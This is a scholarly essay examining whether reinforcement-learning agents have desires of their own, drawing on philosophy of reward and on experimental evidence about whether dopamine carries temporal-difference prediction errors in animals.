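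A programmer could also move the code for r from the environment's part of the program to the agent's without changing any of the numbers. In Tan's description of the pole balancer, the critic already computes r from the new state. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) makes a similar point about a step that processes the input before it reaches a neural network. Many algorithms behave identically whether we count that step as part of the agent or part of the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even whether a system such as a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame of reference we choose.

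Some boundaries are still better than others. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) says that it isn't always clear which lines of code are the agent, and compares this to asking whether the United States and Canada are separate organisms. But it adds that we draw such boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable. By that test, an animal's dopamine cells clearly belong to the animal. Reward code that a company runs on separate machines and replaces for each project belongs much less clearly to the model it trains.

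For the reward theory of desire, the information that goes into the reward matters more than where a program calculates it. The theory requires the agent's own representation of the pole to drive the learning signal. Moving the reward code inside the agent doesn't achieve this if the code still reads the pole's true angle from the simulation. An animal can only rely on its senses, so an artificial sweetener can mislead it about how much energy a drink contains. Some human rewards also depend on the person's own thoughts. *Reward Function Design* suggests that drives related to morality and self-image work this way, and notes that textbook agents rarely have such rewards.

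So animals do differ from the pole balancer here, but the redesign suggested earlier, in which r depends on the agent's own estimate of the angle, would remove the difference. The programmer would still decide what the agent is rewarded for.

### Who decides what counts as a reward

People don't choose what they initially find rewarding. Butlin defines a person's reward function as their "innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values" when they learn what else is valuable. In a normal human reward function, food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't in it, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin specifies "innate" because learned values also affect later learning, as when an animal learns about a light from a tone it already associates with food.

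On this definition, the reward function contains a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that they learn all their other values from it. But Butlin isn't sure that people have a reward function. The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, perhaps with different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether.

In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that any reinforcement learner needs a reward function specified in advance, by a designer or by biology. The reward function sets the criterion for success, and learning can't change that criterion. Suppose the function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will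 choose cheese, and further learning won't lead it to prefer grapes.

Sripada considers several ways around this problem. A designer could let the agent learn its reward function, but the agent would need a higher-order reward function to do so, which would itself be fixed. A designer could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. But if another agent started with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, no moral principle it discovered would influence it.

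A third suggestion is that reward functions are like initial beliefs. People who start with different beliefs can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different reward functions could come to share aims. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond instead to an agent's learned values, which change with experience as beliefs change with evidence. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which evidence doesn't change.

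People can acquire rewards that biology does not specify. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan is innately drawn to athletic displays and to companionship with a father and friends. These attractions lead to an attachment to the team, which then becomes rewarding in itself. Someone who grew up elsewhere might have become attached to another team in the same way.

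Sripada concludes that reinforcement learners can't be truly responsible for what they do, and that the same is true of people if they are reinforcement learners. But this doesn't imply that such agents lack desires. Sripada assumes that the reward function determines what an agent seeks for its own sake, and points out that the agent had no say in this. People have no say in becoming hungry either, and their hunger is still their own. Animals' reward functions are also specified in advance, so if that ruled out desire, animals would have no desires.

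A designer, unlike natural selection, has intentions and preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical paper on when rewards can express goals, includes a case in which the goals are the designer's preferences about what the designer will observe. In that case, δ does follow someone else's standard. But animal breeders have preferences too. People bred retrievers to fetch, and so influenced what these dogs find rewarding, yet when a retriever drops a stick at a visitor's feet, the dog itself wants the visitor to throw it.

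People also adopt rewards from one another. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, examines two ways learning could shape the reward function. In one, something becomes rewarding through its association with other rewards, either in a person's own experience or in what they see happen to others. In the other, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, a person adopts an incentive that someone else pursues. This is hard to reconcile with Butlin's definition, which makes the reward function innate. A child's love of chess, for example, could come from an older sister, and we wouldn't usually conclude that only the sister loves chess.

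Designers also have less control over an agent's preferences than the objection suggests. According to *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, giving something a high reward isn't enough to make an actor-critic agent prefer it. If the agent never does what earns the reward, there is nothing to reinforce. The designer has to guide it toward that behavior in stages, and evolution faces the same problem.

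### Goals that come from learning

If the source of the reward doesn't determine whose goal it is, the agent's history might. Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Learning connects one of the bird's visual states to pecking because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. On this theory, that makes the pecking an action and the bird an agent. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating, but it isn't an agent because its maker built in the connection.

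Butlin thinks this requirement is too weak, because an image classifier also learns. Its trainers show it a picture, it produces a label, and they give it the correct one. Its answers have no effect on which picture comes next. Nobody gives the correct move to a program that learns to play Atari games from the score, so it has to learn which moves lead to high scores later. Butlin argues that this sensitivity to later consequences gives the whole system a goal, whereas the classifier only has parts with functions.

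On this account, the score can come from outside, because feedback from the environment is part of what gives a system goals. But how the system learns from that feedback matters. Suppose a second program learns to copy the game player exactly, using a list of the player's moves as the correct answers. The two would play identically, but Butlin denies that the copy has goals, because its training never took the consequences of its moves into account.

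Butlin presents this as an account of minimal agency, not of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that use a model to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. A goal in the minimal sense is a standard by which actions succeed or fail, so an agent can have the goal of getting more reward even if, as Turner argued, it never thinks about reward. Having such a goal falls short of having a desire, but it answers the claim that a system can't have goals of its own when its reward comes from outside.

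Evolution gave rats hunger, which helps keep them alive, but a program gains nothing from balancing the pole its programmer rewards it for balancing. One could therefore argue that an animal's rewards are its own because they serve its interests. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin responds to a similar claim about feelings, that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that good and bad feelings require. Butlin replies that animals have such feelings about reproduction as well as survival, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind them. Butlin argues that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system.

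The same reply can be made about desire, although someone who thinks desires depend on more than internal processes could resist it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* argues that most cases of self-sacrifice by organisms make sense because they benefit the organism's offspring or relatives. That may explain why natural selection favoured such behaviour. But a parent that dies defending its young isn't maintaining itself, and it would be strange to conclude that it had no desire to protect them.

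### Reward as evidence

So far, reward has had two roles. It teaches the agent, and it is what the agent is supposed to aim at. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that these roles are separate in animals, and begins with two views that try to give reward both roles.

Nativism identifies reward with the innate signals that food, sex and bodily harm produce. It fits temporal-difference learning well, because these signals are simple and reliably follow certain stimuli. But if people ultimately aim at such signals, they pursue love and science only as means to more of them. The best life would then be one spent pressing a button that produced them. De Font-Reaulx replies that people regard such behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as pathological and can resist it on reflection. A nativist could answer that people learn from the signals without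 aiming at them, but would then be conceding that the reward that trains an agent need not be its goal.

The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving what a person wants for its own sake, such as their children's happiness. This would make reward the agent's own in a strong sense. De Font-Reaulx raises two problems with the view. First, people learn many of these goals, and learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. Second, the view treats achieving a sophisticated goal, such as proving a theorem, as if it worked like the reward from calories. The first problem also counts against the demand that reward be the agent's own, because an agent that set all its own standards would need some standard to set them by. No animal could therefore meet the demand in full.

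De Font-Reaulx's alternative is evidentialism, which he explains by comparing reward with perception. Light on the retina leads the brain to represent how far away a cup is, but the representation is about the cup's distance, not the retina. In the same way, a reward signal changes the brain's estimate of what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. On this view, the mind aims at basic value, and the signal is only evidence of it.

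In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step. The agent never observes θ. It observes a signal o, whose probability depends on θ, and uses it to update its beliefs. In standard reinforcement learning, the signal is the basic value, so it can't be wrong. Temporal-difference learning still reaches the correct values if the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

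It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

Such an agent could discount a reward after learning what caused it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new food is good. Good food produces a reward signal 90 per cent of the time, and bad food 30 per cent of the time. After one signal, the probability that the food is good rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If the agent then learns that an electrode produced the signal and would have done so whatever it ate, the probability goes back to 50 per cent, because the signal was equally likely with good and bad food. De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion that we can disregard once we know its source.

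The blog post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defends a similar view, comparing reward signals to a screen through which people see their own values. In the doctoral dissertation *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx goes further and argues that rational agents don't determine an option's value any more than they determine its weight. Instead, they represent its value as existing independently of them and estimate it from evidence. On this view, an external source of reward is no cause for suspicion.

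Evidentialism gives a different reason to doubt that the pole balancer has a standard of its own. When a faulty wire delivers a false penalty, the critic lowers its prediction just as it would after a real fall. Nothing the agent represents could make r count as misleading. The same would be true if r had come from evolution, so the doubt doesn't depend on r coming from a programmer. It may also apply to simple animals, if they can't discount a reward signal they have reason to distrust.

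Under evidentialism, however, an agent still has starting points that it didn't choose. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Nothing in the world needs to correspond to it, just as someone could devote their life to holiness even if holiness didn't exist. But something has to determine how the mind interprets its signals. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has done this for people. A programmer would presumably do it for an artificial agent by choosing the initial probabilities and the rule that links signals to value.

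### A rat under an experimenter's control

A programmer can change an agent's reward at any time, but normally nobody has that kind of control over an animal's reward signals. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a blog post, compares a reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world to an agent with desires plus "a little demon" that manipulates them. The comparison suggests that controlling an agent's desires doesn't necessarily make them someone else's. We can test this by replacing the demon with an experimenter.

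Researchers could put a rat in a cage with a wooden block and use a device to make the rat's dopamine neurons fire whenever a camera shows it touching the block. The block brings no food or anything else that rats like. Experiments that stimulate these neurons suggest that the rat would start to seek out the block.

If dopamine carries the error δ, the device changes the error directly and leaves the reward r at 0. If the device adds 1 to the error the brain computes, the value of touching the block levels off at 1, just as a drug that adds a fixed amount to the error keeps an addict's predictions too high. If the device instead holds the total error at 1, the value rises without limit. In both cases, the rat learns to predict a reward it never gets.

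The original reward theory implies that this rat doesn't desire the block for its own sake. The camera triggers the dopamine, so the rat's representation of the block doesn't drive the learning signal. If the experimenter switches off the device, the block's value will fade, as the tone's did when the juice stopped. But it is also hard to say that the rat wants the block as a means, because it isn't clear to what end. The rat knows nothing about the device. Perhaps the stimulation feels good and the rat wants that feeling, but the theory doesn't require any feeling.

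Pober's revised theory implies that the rat wants the block, because its reward system predicts that touching it will be rewarding. The motivational view implies this too if the rat reliably goes to the block. An evidentialist could agree and add that the rat has been misled about the block's value. Unlike a person, the rat can't find out about the device and correct for it.

If the rat does want the block, the desire is the rat's. The experimenter wants data and might have been just as happy to use a ball. The experimenter caused the rat's desire and can remove it, but that doesn't make it the experimenter's desire, just as an advertiser can make someone want a car without wanting the car. If a programmer and an agent both want the pole to stay up, there are still two desires.

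Now suppose the experimenter removes the camera and rewires the rat's brain so that the rat's own recognition of the block excites its dopamine cells. The experimenter has again decided what the rat finds rewarding, but now the rat's representation of the block drives the signal, and would continue to do so if the experimenter left. On the original theory, the rat now desires to touch the block for its own sake. If the experimenter also installs a remote switch that can cut the new connection, nothing else in the rat changes until someone uses it. The switch may make the rat less free, but it is hard to see how an unused switch could stop the rat from wanting to touch the block.

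An ordinary rat also has hunger, thirst and fear, so its desire for the block is in a sense foreign to it. If it goes without food to keep touching the block, we might say that the device has turned it against what it really wants. The pole balancer has no earlier desires for its reward to override. The closest animal would be a rat whose dopamine cells had been influenced only by the camera and the device since birth. If it desired the block, that desire couldn't conflict with any others produced by its reward system. On the original reward theory, this rat would desire nothing for its own sake, despite having a brain and real dopamine, because nothing it represents drives its learning signal.

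## How closely dopamine matches the temporal-difference error

The example of the rat and the block assumed that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error δ. Neuroscientists have tested this assumption for about thirty years. It fits dopamine well in one part of the brain and badly in at least one other. Since 2022, researchers have used a rival account to challenge it even where the fit looked best.

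### The monkey recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague made the comparison in 1997 in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, using recordings from midbrain dopamine neurons in monkeys learning to expect juice or apple after a flash of light. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a journalist's survey of the current dispute, describes the results. Before training, the light had no effect on the neurons, but the juice made them fire faster. After training, they fired in a burst when the light came on instead of when the juice arrived. If no juice followed the light, their firing dipped.

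The error δ followed the same pattern in the earlier example with the tone and the juice. The match was impressive because computer scientists had already been using the algorithm for their own purposes, such as training a program to play backgammon in 1992.

Other teams later found the same pattern in rodents, and the review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists 24 monkey studies that support it. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, most midbrain dopamine neurons respond this way for one or two tenths of a second at a time.

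Dopamine firing doesn't match δ perfectly. Dopamine neurons usually still respond a little to a reward that the animal fully expects, when δ should be 0. The standard explanation is that animals can't time the delay before the reward exactly, so it always comes as a slight surprise. The dips in firing are also smaller than the bursts, because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to slow down.

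### Adding an error to an expected reward

Recordings can't establish that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using a procedure called blocking. Rats first learned that a tone meant they could get sucrose by going to a port. The experimenters then added a light to the tone, again followed by sucrose. Rats trained this way learn little about the light, because the tone already predicts the sucrose and there is no prediction error to learn from.

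The experimenters used light-sensitive proteins to make the rats' dopamine neurons fire for one second as the sucrose arrived, when these neurons would normally be almost silent. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, and another received the laser but lacked the protein. They then presented the cue light alone, without sucrose. On the first such trial, the rats stimulated during sucrose delivery spent significantly more time at the port than either control group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

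This is roughly what the formula implies. Suppose the predictions from the two cues add up, with the tone at 1 and the light at 0, and the sucrose is worth 1. The error is then 0. If the stimulation adds 0.5 to the error on every trial, both cues gain value until their predictions total 1.5, which leaves the light at 0.25.

In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sucrose with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the cue, but rats that received stimulation with the water kept going to the port. Some of the difference remained the next day, without stimulation. The stimulation apparently didn't make the drink itself more rewarding, since rats stimulated while drinking one of two equally liked flavours didn't come to prefer it. So the stimulation seems to have changed the error δ but not the reward r, like the device attached to the rat with the block.

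It is less clear what the rats learned. A plain critic stores only how much reward a cue predicts. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, with and without reward. The rats associated each cue with whatever came after it, even another worthless cue, but the cues did not acquire value of their own. Steinberg's rats may therefore have gone to the port because the light made them think of sucrose in particular, which V cannot represent.

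### Teleporting mice

Many researchers have found that dopamine rises over several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Berke's group took this as evidence that dopamine release follows the value V. But δ can also rise, since it is approximately the change in value from one moment to the next. If V is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on successive steps and γ = 0.9, the errors are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32.

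Ordinary learning would remove these errors, so anyone who holds that dopamine carries δ has to explain why they persist. One possibility is that stored values fade. If learning adds αδ to a value on each trial and fading removes a fraction φ of it, the value stops changing when αδ = φV. Then δ = (φ/α)V, so the error is proportional to the value. A ramp alone therefore can't show whether dopamine carries the error or the value.

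Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to separate them in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*. Mice with their heads held in place watched a scene that simulated movement along a track at constant speed, and received a drop of water at the end. The experimenters measured activity in the dopamine fibres of the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. As the mice learned the task, this activity began to ramp up over the three to four seconds before the water.

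On some trials, the scene suddenly jumped forward. Long and short jumps ended at the same place, so if dopamine carried V, it should have reached the same level after both and continued to rise. If it carried the error, there should have been a brief burst, larger after the longer jump. For example, if V is 0.6 at the landing point, a jump from a place where V is 0.1 gives an error of about 0.5, and a jump from a place where V is 0.4 gives about 0.2. Kim and colleagues found brief bursts that peaked at 2.25 times the height of the normal ramp after long jumps and 1.35 times after short ones.

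When the scene froze for five seconds, the signal returned to baseline, as an error should when value stops changing. This test is weaker, because the mice may have thought the trial was over. In another experiment, the signal was higher when the scene moved at double speed and lower at half speed, although value at the end of the track should be the same at any speed.

Kim's team also found ramps in the firing of dopamine neurons, which Mohebi and colleagues had not. But Kim's mice got their water whatever they did, so the experiment doesn't show whether dopamine follows value when an animal has to decide how hard to work, which is what Berke's group studied. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) report in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that ramps appear only when the gaps between trials are short relative to the trials, which a complete account of δ in the brain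 would also have to explain.

### Actor and critic in the striatum

If the brain computes δ, it must also predict value and use the error to adjust behaviour. Barto suggested in 1995 that the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, work as an actor-critic system, and Houk and colleagues made a similar proposal. In the best-known version, the ventral striatum is the critic, the dorsal striatum is the actor, and dopamine neurons combine the critic's predictions with reward signals and send the resulting error to both.

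*Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning*, a study of newly hatched chicks, reviews the support for this mapping. The striatum sends some of the main connections to the dopamine neurons, damage to it impairs learning from reward, and its neurons respond around the time of reward in both mammals and birds. These findings suggest that the striatum is involved in reinforcement learning, but they don't show how its parts divide the work.

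*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers conditioned mice by directly stimulating the lateral nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that seems to specialise in learning values. Dopamine activity then showed temporal-difference errors. This suggests that fixed wiring between the accumbens and the dopamine neurons turns a value into something like a change in value, which is the step from V to δ.

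However, the ventral striatum differs from a critic in some ways. A trained pole balancer acts the same after its critic is removed, but rats with too little dopamine in the nucleus accumbens immediately stop working as hard for food. The ventral striatum must therefore influence action directly, through incentive salience or some other route. The mapping also wrongly assumes that dopamine delivers the same error everywhere.

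### An error about actions

The tail of the striatum receives dopamine that hardly responds to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, measured this dopamine in mice that heard a burst of overlapping tones and had to go to one port if the tones were mostly low and to another if they were mostly high. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It did not respond to the tones themselves or change when rewards were larger or smaller than usual.

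The signal did depend on how predictable the movement was. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed or turning angle could not account for this. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that it is an action prediction error. If π is the predicted probability of the action that the animal takes, this error is

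1 − π

When a mouse turns left, its error is 0.5 if it had a 50 per cent chance of turning left and 0.05 if it had a 95 per cent chance.

The ordinary actor update already contains this quantity. In the lever-pressing agent, the slope of the log-probability of pressing is 1 − π, so after a press the rule becomes θ ← θ + βδ(1 − π). Greenstreet's proposal amounts to adding a second learner that leaves out δ, so it strengthens whatever the animal has just done in that situation, regardless of the outcome.

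A learner with only action prediction errors can't discover which actions lead to reward. Each press raises θ by β(1 − π), and each decision not to press lowers it by βπ. Since presses occur with probability π, the two effects cancel on average. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a system with only action prediction errors never learned the task, but adding them to an actor-critic system made it learn faster. Once reward had made one response to a sound more common, repetition further strengthened the link between the sound and that response.

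Results from mice fit this account. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice chose correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail as a mouse made its choice gradually made it more likely to repeat that choice when it heard the same sound. Yet the mice did not seek out places where they received this stimulation. When they could choose freely between two ports, they were drawn to a port paired with stimulation in the ventral striatum, but not to one paired with stimulation in the tail.

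This is a problem for the reward theory if any signal that strengthens recent behaviour counts as a reward signal. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum is such a signal, and an unexpected left turn contributes to it, but that doesn't mean the mouse desires left turns. The theory has to require a reward learning signal, and the presence of dopamine isn't enough to identify one.

The study also bears on whether dopamine affects movement directly, because stimulation in the tail did not start or change movements. Greenstreet and colleagues cite recent work on other dopamine pathways in which stimulation at natural levels produced learning but did not trigger or invigorate movement. Berke's evidence for immediate effects on action may therefore partly reflect unnaturally strong stimulation, although this would not explain why rats with depleted dopamine avoid effort.

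### New sounds and neutral cues

Things other than reward also affect dopamine in the ventral striatum. Kutlu (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli release dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. Animals are slower to learn that a familiar stimulus predicts something, and raising or lowering the dopamine response during familiarisation changed how well the mice later learned about the stimulus. An earlier mouse study, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, had located responses to novelty in the tail of the striatum and concluded that ventral dopamine "purely signals RPE", or reward prediction error.

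One way to defend the match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error δ is to count novelty as a small reward and add it to r. The reward theory would then imply that mice desire new things for their own sake. Perhaps they do, since many animals explore without any other incentive.

Errors about neutral cues are harder to treat as rewards. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used sensory preconditioning, in which rats first learn that one neutral cue predicts another, and then that the second cue predicts food. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and part of the dorsal striatum followed errors in predicting the neutral cues during the first stage, when there was no reward to predict. In the later stage, it followed errors in predicting reward.

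The successor representation in Llama raised the same difficulty. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) review similar evidence from rats and humans and argue that dopamine carries information beyond value.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, accept that the original theory is probably too simple. They argue that a suitably generalised prediction error explains dopamine's ramps, its responses to sensory and motor events, and its influence on which action an animal selects. For example, the brain might calculate separate errors for separate features of a situation, or for actions. They also acknowledge that some other findings seem to need a different kind of explanation.

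Broadening the theory makes it fit more data, but it also makes prediction errors less specific to reward. Sandeep Robert Datta, one of the coauthors, told The Transmitter that dopamine seems to signal "errors in general". If so, δ is one kind of prediction error among several, and someone who finds prediction errors in a brain or a program still has to show that they concern reward.

Evidence from songbirds is more encouraging for the reward theory. The Transmitter reports that a young bird's dopamine neurons respond to errors in its song, although nobody rewards it for singing well. When a female calls back to an adult male, his dopamine neurons stop responding to water and to his own song and respond to her call instead. A bird might plausibly want both to sing well and to hear a female reply.

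### Looking backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the temporal-difference account altogether. That account holds that when an animal encounters a cue, it predicts how much reward will follow. They proposed instead that when an animal receives a reward, it looks back in memory for the cause.

Suppose that, in a thousand moments, a cue occurs 100 times and food 10 times, always after the cue. Looking forward, the probability of food after a cue is 0.1. Looking back, the probability that a cue came before the food is 1. An animal can convert the second figure into the first with Bayes' rule:

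P(food | cue) = P(cue | food) × P(food) / P(cue) = 1 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1

Their algorithm compares how often a cue comes before reward with how often it would do so by chance. On this account, dopamine marks an event as a "meaningful causal target", an event whose cause the animal should work out. Sugar is meaningful from birth, and a cue becomes meaningful once the animal learns that it leads to sugar. The algorithm also reproduces the standard findings, including blocking and the dopamine response that remains when a reward is expected.

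Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests to separate the two theories, measuring dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine carries δ, the response should be largest at first and then shrink slightly as the setting comes to predict sugar. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn to like it.

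In another test, the cue stopped leading to sugar. The mice soon stopped licking at the cue, but it continued to trigger dopamine release long afterwards. A plain critic's prediction would fall towards 0, as V(tone) did when the juice stopped. Schroeder's theory relies on that fall to distinguish things desired for themselves from things desired as means, so the lasting dopamine response makes the distinction harder to apply.

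The experimenters also trained mice on a sequence of two cues followed by sugar, and strongly suppressed dopamine from the start of the second cue until the sugar arrived. Their simulations of temporal-difference learning predicted that the mice would learn nothing and that the first cue would produce a large dip in dopamine. But all the mice learned the task, and the first cue came to raise dopamine.

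Jeong and colleagues also did not see the error move gradually backwards from reward to cue, as it does through the wait in the juice example. Amo and colleagues had reported this shift in another study that year, so the point remains disputed.

These experiments refute particular temporal-difference models, each of which relies on the experimenter's guess about how the animal divides its experience into states. Jeong and colleagues concede that a model with different states might fit their data. Joe Paton, whose group repeated the tests, told The Transmitter that models with reward prediction errors can explain most of the results. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the 2022 study, replied that no single version explains them all and that the theory risks being able to fit any result.

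### Head-to-head tests

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two theories directly. Mice learned that an odour led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then got extra water without warning between presentations of the odour. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but always after a different odour.

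Unannounced water made the mice lick less at the original odour and reduced the dopamine response to it. Announced water had no clear effect on licking and reduced the dopamine response much less. The temporal-difference formula can explain this. The error at the odour is γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s′) is the value of the odour and V(s) is the value of waiting, which unannounced water raises. If γ = 1 and the odour is worth 0.75, raising the value of waiting from 0 to 0.4 reduces the error from 0.75 to 0.35. Announced water raises the value of waiting less because at least one odour always comes between waiting and the water.

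The causal-association model, by contrast, predicted a similar fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the result.

But temporal-difference learning succeeded only with suitable states. A version that left out the time between trials predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing of this interval predicted a fall in both. In the version that worked best, mice are unsure whether the next trial is about to begin. This choice of states looks like the flexibility that worries Namboodiri. To meet the objection, the team trained small neural networks to predict value from the odours and water alone, using the temporal-difference error as feedback. The networks developed similar states without anyone building them in.

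In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the causal-association account by arguing that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly the same, since both came before water. With announced water, every reward still followed some odour, which would protect the original association. This might rescue the account, but it adds an assumption that the model in the 2025 comparison did not have.

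A second paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), reports that mice's learning rate from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, so they learn about as much in an hour from a few widely spaced rewards as from many close together. The standard rule, with its fixed learning rate α, doesn't account for this, but one could make α depend on the interval. With a reward every minute and α = 0.01, a prediction moves about 45 per cent of the way to its target in an hour. With a reward every ten minutes and α = 0.1, it moves about 47 per cent. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using δ with a fixed α than against δ itself.

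### What would break the comparison

Schroeder's theory doesn't require temporal differences. A signal equal to r − V would be enough, and so would the relative scores that GRPO uses. Dopamine ramps, uncertain timing and variable learning rates make the brain less like the pole balancer, but they don't affect whether the brain has a reward learning signal. The same is true if the brain's critic draws on a model of the world, as dopamine's immediate response to satiety suggests it does.

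The comparison would fail if dopamine did not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. On the causal-association account, an animal should also learn what causes punishments, because they are meaningful events too, and The Transmitter reports that foot shocks also release dopamine in mice. If triggering dopamine release were enough to make something desired, a mouse would desire the shock. Something else in the brain would have to mark the shock as bad, whereas in the temporal-difference model a negative δ does this.

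Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington have proposed another account, under which dopamine would not match the temporal-difference error. In their model, dopamine sets the learning rate, α. A rise in dopamine would then make the animal learn faster, but another signal would determine the direction of learning.

Stimulation experiments count against both possibilities, at least for ventral dopamine. Animals press levers and return to places for stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, they avoid places where experimenters inhibit these neurons. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats while the rats received water in place of sucrose. If dopamine only set the learning rate, the rats should have lost interest faster, but they lost interest more slowly.

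The reward theorist still has to recognise a reward learning signal without assuming what the animal wants. One option is to require that the signal depend on outcomes, and that it make the preceding behaviour more likely after some outcomes and less likely after others. Action prediction errors fail this test because they ignore outcomes. Errors about neutral cues also fail if they only improve the animal's predictions. The errors δ in the pole balancer and in PPO pass, since the test doesn't require dopamine or neurons. But if the same dopamine release in the accumbens carries both kinds of error, as Costa and colleagues suggest, a surprising but worthless cue might also strengthen behaviour and so count as a reward under the test.

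This question matters more for Pober's revised theory, because it places desire in the reward system's predictions. Temporal-difference learning needs such predictions to calculate δ. If Jeong and colleagues are right, an animal instead derives its predictions from memories of what came before past rewards and stores them in a map of causes and effects. The closest counterpart to that map in an artificial agent would be a learned model of the world, which the pole balancer doesn't have.

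## Where animals and artificial agents get their primary reward

Computing a prediction error requires a reward to compare with the prediction. The pole balancer receives its reward as a number. An animal receives no such number, so it has to work out from its own senses that an apple was worth eating. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox".

Neuroscientists have traced much of how mammals get primary reward from food and water. Songbirds are a useful second case because they learn to sing without such rewards.

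### From the mouth to the blood

When a thirsty mouse drinks, water reaches its mouth at once, its gut soon afterwards and its blood after about ten minutes. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022), Grove, Gray and colleagues recorded individual dopamine neurons in mice during and after drinking. They kept the mice from water overnight, then gave them a bottle for five minutes. As the mice licked, 22 per cent of the neurons became active. A second wave of activity, in 39 per cent of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first sip, when the bottle was already gone.

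Several controls suggest that the change in the blood caused the second wave. Mice that drank a similar amount of salty water, which dehydrates them, had the response to licking but not the later one. Water delivered to the stomach through a tube produced the later response without drinking. Injecting water into the abdomen activated many dopamine neurons, injecting concentrated salt inhibited many, and both effects followed the concentration of the blood. Liquid food also activated some neurons while it was in the gut and some after the mice had absorbed it, but a neuron's response to food did not predict its response to water.

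Grove and colleagues then tested whether mice learn from the late response. They offered the mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one flavour sent an equal volume of water into the mouse's stomach, and each lick of the other sent salt solution. The mice couldn't tell from the taste which drink would rehydrate them, but after a few training sessions they strongly preferred the one that did. When the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons only after removing the drink, the mice did not develop this preference.

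In the juice example, the juice was assumed to be worth 1. In a real animal, the taste is partly a cue, like the tone, and gets some of its value from the later rehydration of the blood. The response to rehydration looks more like a primary reward, because it can train the mouse even if no further benefit follows.

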